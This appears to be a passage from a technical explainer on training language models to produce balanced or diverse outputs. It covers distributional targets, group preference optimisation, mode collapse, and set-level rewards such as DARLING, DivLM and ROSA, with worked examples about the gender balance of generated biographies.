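The original odds that a biography is about a woman are 1 to 9. If β is 1 and the bonus is ln 9 (about 2.2), the formula multiplies these odds by 9. They become 9 to 9, so half of the biographies are about women.

The same bonus gives other results if anything else changes:

| Original share of women | Penalty weight β | Share after training with a bonus of ln 9 |
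|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 50% |
| 20% | 1 | 69% |
| 10% | 2 | 25% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 90% |
| 50% | 1 | 90% |

The last row shows what happens if the developer repeats the training, starting from the balanced model. The result also depends on the rest of the reward. If the reward model scores biographies of women 0.5 lower for some unrelated reason, the first row becomes 38% instead of 50%.

The bonus therefore implements the developer's preference but misrepresents it. It scores every biography of a woman above an equally good biography of a man, although the developer doesn't believe that one is better than the other. A utility such as −(p − 0.5)² represents the preference directly. It depends on the whole policy, like the general utilities in the previous section, and it peaks at 50% for any starting model.

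### Setting the target directly

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) developed an early method that starts from a target instead of a bonus. The developer defines a feature, which is 1 if a text has some property and 0 if it doesn't, and sets a target for its average across generated texts. The target can constrain every text, as with 100% for "is about sport", or only the distribution, as with 50% for "is about a woman".

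Many distributions meet a given target. A model could alternate forever between one biography of a woman and one of a man. Khalifa and colleagues choose the distribution that meets the targets and diverges least from the original model, so that it keeps the original's fluency and variety. For a single feature, this distribution is

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(λ × feature)

This is the bonus formula again, with λ as the bonus and β equal to 1. But here the method calculates λ from the target, so it finds ln 9 for a model that starts at 10% and ln 4 for one that starts at 20%. It works as follows:

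1. Draw many texts from the original model and record their features.
2. Give each text a weight of exp(λ × feature), and adjust λ until the weighted averages are close to the targets.
3. Train a new model to imitate the resulting distribution. This step is necessary because the formula gives the relative probability of any two texts but can't generate text.
4. Draw the training texts from the original model at first, then from the new model whenever it has come closer to the target distribution.

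Khalifa and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, after further training on Wikipedia biographies. The first row below comes from one experiment, and the other four are targets they set together in another.

| Biographies about | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
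| Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

The model came close to the targets for business and sports, whose shares had to decrease, but fell well short where a share had to increase. Part of the shortfall may come from step 2, which stopped once the squared error was below 0.01, allowing a miss of up to ten percentage points on a single target. The miss for women was 13 points, so imperfect imitation in step 3 probably contributed too. When Khalifa and colleagues set targets of 100% scientists and 50% women, they got biographies that were 74.7% scientists and 28.8% women.

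The method kept much more variety than reward training did. In one test, the goal was to generate text that a classifier would label "very positive". A model trained with a reward and a divergence penalty wrote the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism, 4,418 times in 10,000 samples. Each copy earns the full reward, so a reward for single texts does not discourage repetition.

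### Learning from comparisons between groups

Khalifa and colleagues need a developer who can name the feature and the target. Wang and colleagues instead learn from pairs of groups, one preferred and one rejected. They extend direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without fitting a separate reward model. DPO treats the change in an answer's probability as its reward:

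r(y) = β ln(new probability of y / original probability of y)

It then applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between the two answers' rewards. Wang and colleagues replace each answer's reward with an average over a group of k answers to the same prompt:

loss = −ln σ(average r in the preferred group − average r in the rejected group)

Here σ is the logistic function. A second version, based on the IPO method, pushes the difference towards a fixed margin instead of making it as large as possible. The group versions are called mDPO and mIPO.

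This loss compares groups, but it still averages a separate reward for each answer, which limits the preferences it can express. Suppose someone prefers three biographies of women and three of men to six of men, and also to six of women. Let w and m be the rewards for biographies of women and men. The first preference requires (w + m)/2 > m, so w > m. The second requires m > w, which is the same contradiction as with the lender's two applicants. If both comparisons are equally common, the DPO version of the loss is lowest when w = m, which leaves the share of women at its original 10%.

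The method can still work when the rejected groups all err in the same direction, because the loss then moves the model the right way. Wang and colleagues also added a standard term in their experiment on random numbers that raises the probability of the training samples, because without it the model chose numbers outside the requested range. Such a term would itself favour a share of 50% if it were applied to balanced groups of biographies.

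For that experiment, they built about 3,000 pairs of groups in which the preferred numbers were evenly spread and the rejected ones were not. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and tested it on 100 new prompts. Comparing groups usually gave a more even spread than comparing single answers. mIPO beat IPO on 95% of prompts, and mDPO beat DPO on 80%. But the single-answer methods already beat plain imitation of the preferred numbers on at least 98% of prompts.

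In another experiment, Llama 3 8B wrote the preferred groups of stories with instructions to use five different genres, and an older model wrote the rejected groups without such instructions. GPT-4o judged the results.

| Training | Answers per group | Quality, out of 14 | Distance from an even spread of genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 10.57 | 0.170 |
| mDPO | 3 | 10.67 | 0.126 |
| mDPO | 5 | 11.48 | 0.142 |
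| IPO | 1 | 10.62 | 0.125 |
| mIPO | 3 | 11.19 | 0.094 |
| mIPO | 5 | 10.81 | 0.050 |

Training on groups of answers improved both quality and diversity. Increasing the group size from three to five, however, made mDPO's stories better but less varied, and mIPO's worse but more varied.

Wang and colleagues also trained an image generator on pictures of people in various jobs. They measured the chance that two random pictures show people of different genders, which is at most 0.5. It was 0.11 for the original model, 0.28 after DPO, 0.32 after imitating the balanced pictures, and 0.35 after mDPO with groups of six. Much of the gain therefore came from having balanced examples to copy.

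Comparing groups of answers also helps when labels are unreliable. Wang and colleagues sometimes labelled every answer from a large model as better than every answer from a small one, which is true on average but often wrong for a single pair. With these labels, comparing groups worked better than comparing single answers. It had no advantage when GPT-4o labelled each comparison individually.

In these experiments, the researchers decided which groups were preferable rather than asking people to compare them. The results show that a model can learn from such comparisons, but they don't show what balance or variety people would choose.

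### Why reward training narrows a model's answers

The bonus formula also explains why language models often become repetitive during training. When β is small, a small difference in reward produces a large change in relative probability. With β at 0.001, an answer whose reward is 0.01 higher than another's becomes about 22,000 times as likely relative to it. If two answers have equal rewards, their relative probabilities don't change, whatever β is, so biographies of women and men with the same reward would stay at 1 to 9. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes that the loss of diversity follows from the objective itself, so a better training algorithm would not prevent it.

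The paper's remedy, called MARA, raises the reward of good answers that the original model rarely gives, by just enough to make all good answers equally likely in the best policy. MARA calculates this increase from the original model's probabilities. If two good answers have probabilities of 10% and 90%, the reward of the rarer one rises by β ln 9. In tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, MARA increased diversity with no loss of quality. But it balances individual answers rather than categories, so if there are more good biographies of men than of women, women will still be in the minority.

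Another remedy divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this inverse probability scaling and finds that it makes each outcome's frequency proportional to its reward. Suppose the outcomes are "woman" and "man", and both have a reward of 1. When women have a 10% share, the scaled rewards are 10 for "woman" and 1.1 for "man". At 50%, both are 2, so training no longer favors either outcome. With rewards of 3 for "woman" and 7 for "man", the share of women would become 30%. Unlike a fixed bonus, this method has the same target balance for any starting model if the divergence penalty is small.

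### Rewards for sets of answers

A more general approach is to score several answers together. *Poly-EPO* (2026) describes set reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to one prompt and they all share a single reward for the set. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), the model instead writes a list of different answers in one go, and the reward counts how many of the correct answers are in the list. Because the list is a single output, an ordinary reward can measure its variety.

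*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that keeps a separate reward for each answer but makes it depend on the other answers. DARLING draws eight answers to each prompt and uses a classifier to decide which ones mean the same thing. It then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. If two of four jokes use the same pun, each of those two differs from two of the other three, so its score is multiplied by 2/3. The other two jokes keep their full scores.

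The DARLING paper compares its method with the same algorithm rewarding quality alone, using two sizes of Llama trained on 10,000 prompts. One standard benchmark measured how often each model's answers won, with GPT-4o as the judge, and another counted how many different answers each model gave to the same prompt.

| Model | Training | Win rate | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
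| 8B | Quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| 8B | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| 70B | None | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| 70B | Quality only | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| 70B | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

The smaller model lost more than half of its variety when trained on quality alone. Training with DARLING avoided this loss and also produced better answers, an improvement that Li and colleagues attribute to wider exploration during training. When asked four times where to shop for a wallet, the larger model originally recommended Amazon every time, but after training with DARLING it recommended three different shops.

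A reward for diversity can also encourage bad answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) warns that irrelevant, malformed or needlessly long answers can score well on a reward based only on diversity. It therefore gives the diversity reward only to answers above a quality threshold. It also compares each answer with the most similar one in the set, so that one very odd answer can't make a repetitive set look varied.

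Solati Dehkordi and Lampos use a similar gate in DivLM, their method for short stories. A story must first follow the prompt, be complete and contain no commentary about itself. If it passes a threshold on these checks, it earns a further reward when the stories in its set are spread evenly over genres, styles and tones and don't reuse names. On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, DivLM raised measures of diversity by more than 9% on average compared with other methods, while preserving quality.

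The formula for an even spread wouldn't work for the biographies. It scores each text by how far the count for its category is from the ideal count. In a set of five men and one woman, the ideal is three of each, so both counts are off by two and all six biographies get the same score. The training algorithm learns only from differences within a set, so it would learn nothing here. With three styles and counts of four, one and one, the rarer styles score higher because their counts are closer to the ideal of two.

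### Diversity from uncertainty about the reward

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) argues that diversity bonuses in general can rank policies badly. Suppose answers A and B are correct and C is wrong. Under a reward like DARLING's, a policy that gives A and C equally often scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that gives A 95% of the time and C 5% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, although it is almost always right. The best policy in this example still splits its answers between A and B, so the bad ranking matters only before training reaches that policy. DARLING still improved quality in the tests by Li and colleagues.

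Their alternative, ROSA, replaces the single reward function with several, each with a probability. For the biographies, one function could give 1 for a woman and the other 1 for a man, with equal probability, as if the developer didn't know which the next reader wanted. ROSA draws a set of answers, finds the best answer under each function, and averages those best scores. If p is the share of women and a set has n answers, the expected score is

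½(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) + ½(1 − pⁿ)

| Share of women | Sets of one | Sets of two | Sets of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A 50% share is the only optimum whenever there are two or more answers, whatever the original model did, though every share is equally good if there is only one. ROSA therefore encodes the preference for a 50% share itself, while the ln 9 bonus only imitated its effect.

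Other targets need more care. If the developer wants 30% women and gives the two functions probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, sets of two lead to exactly 30%, but sets of eight lead to 47% because a set that large nearly always contains at least one biography of each kind. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues give a formula for the resulting shares, so a developer can choose probabilities that suit the size of the set.

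In one test of ROSA, Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, was trained on sets of eight answers to mathematics problems. Four reward functions each required a correct answer within a different range of lengths, from under 400 characters to over 4,000. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and was just as accurate. In another test, eight judges scored each answer, but only some of them (six, three or one) had the correct solution, and the model was not told which. ROSA handled the bad judges better than ordinary training and two methods designed to be cautious when judges disagree.

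Someone must supply ROSA with the reward functions and their probabilities, which is more information than a single reward model provides. This is easy for biographies, but for "interesting stories" it requires knowing what different readers want and how common each taste is.

### How many answers a judgement needs

As with a lender's decisions, it is hard to judge a model's balance from a few answers. If 10% of a model's biographies are about women, a set of eight will include no biographies of women 43% of the time. Measuring a share near 50% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 400 biographies. A person can't read that many for each comparison, so a program has to count them or the person has to work from a summary.

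Training can use much smaller sets because errors average out over many updates. The methods above used two to eight answers per set. But averaging doesn't remove every error when the score isn't linear. Suppose 30% of biographies should be about women, and the penalty is the squared difference between that target and the share in each set. A set of two can only have a share of 0%, 50% or 100%, which miss the target by 30, 20 and 70 percentage points. The average penalty is lowest when the model writes 10% of its biographies about women. With sets of eight, it is lowest at 27%, which is much closer to the target.

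Wang and colleagues correct for a similar error in mIPO. They use the variation within each group to estimate how much of the squared difference comes from chance, then subtract that amount. The same correction would put the optimum for the biographies at 30%, even with groups of two. Larger groups would still make each estimate less noisy, since its variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the number of answers. A model could write only about women when asked for a nurse's biography and only about men when asked for an engineer's, and still write about women 50% of the time overall. Sets of answers to one prompt would reveal this, but not whether a model that advises a lender treats groups A and B alike, because each prompt describes an applicant from only one group. DARLING, DivLM, ROSA and the group comparisons of Wang and colleagues all build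 each set from answers to a single prompt. To train for consistency, a developer would have to put answers to matching prompts about A and B in the same set and reward the model when they agree.
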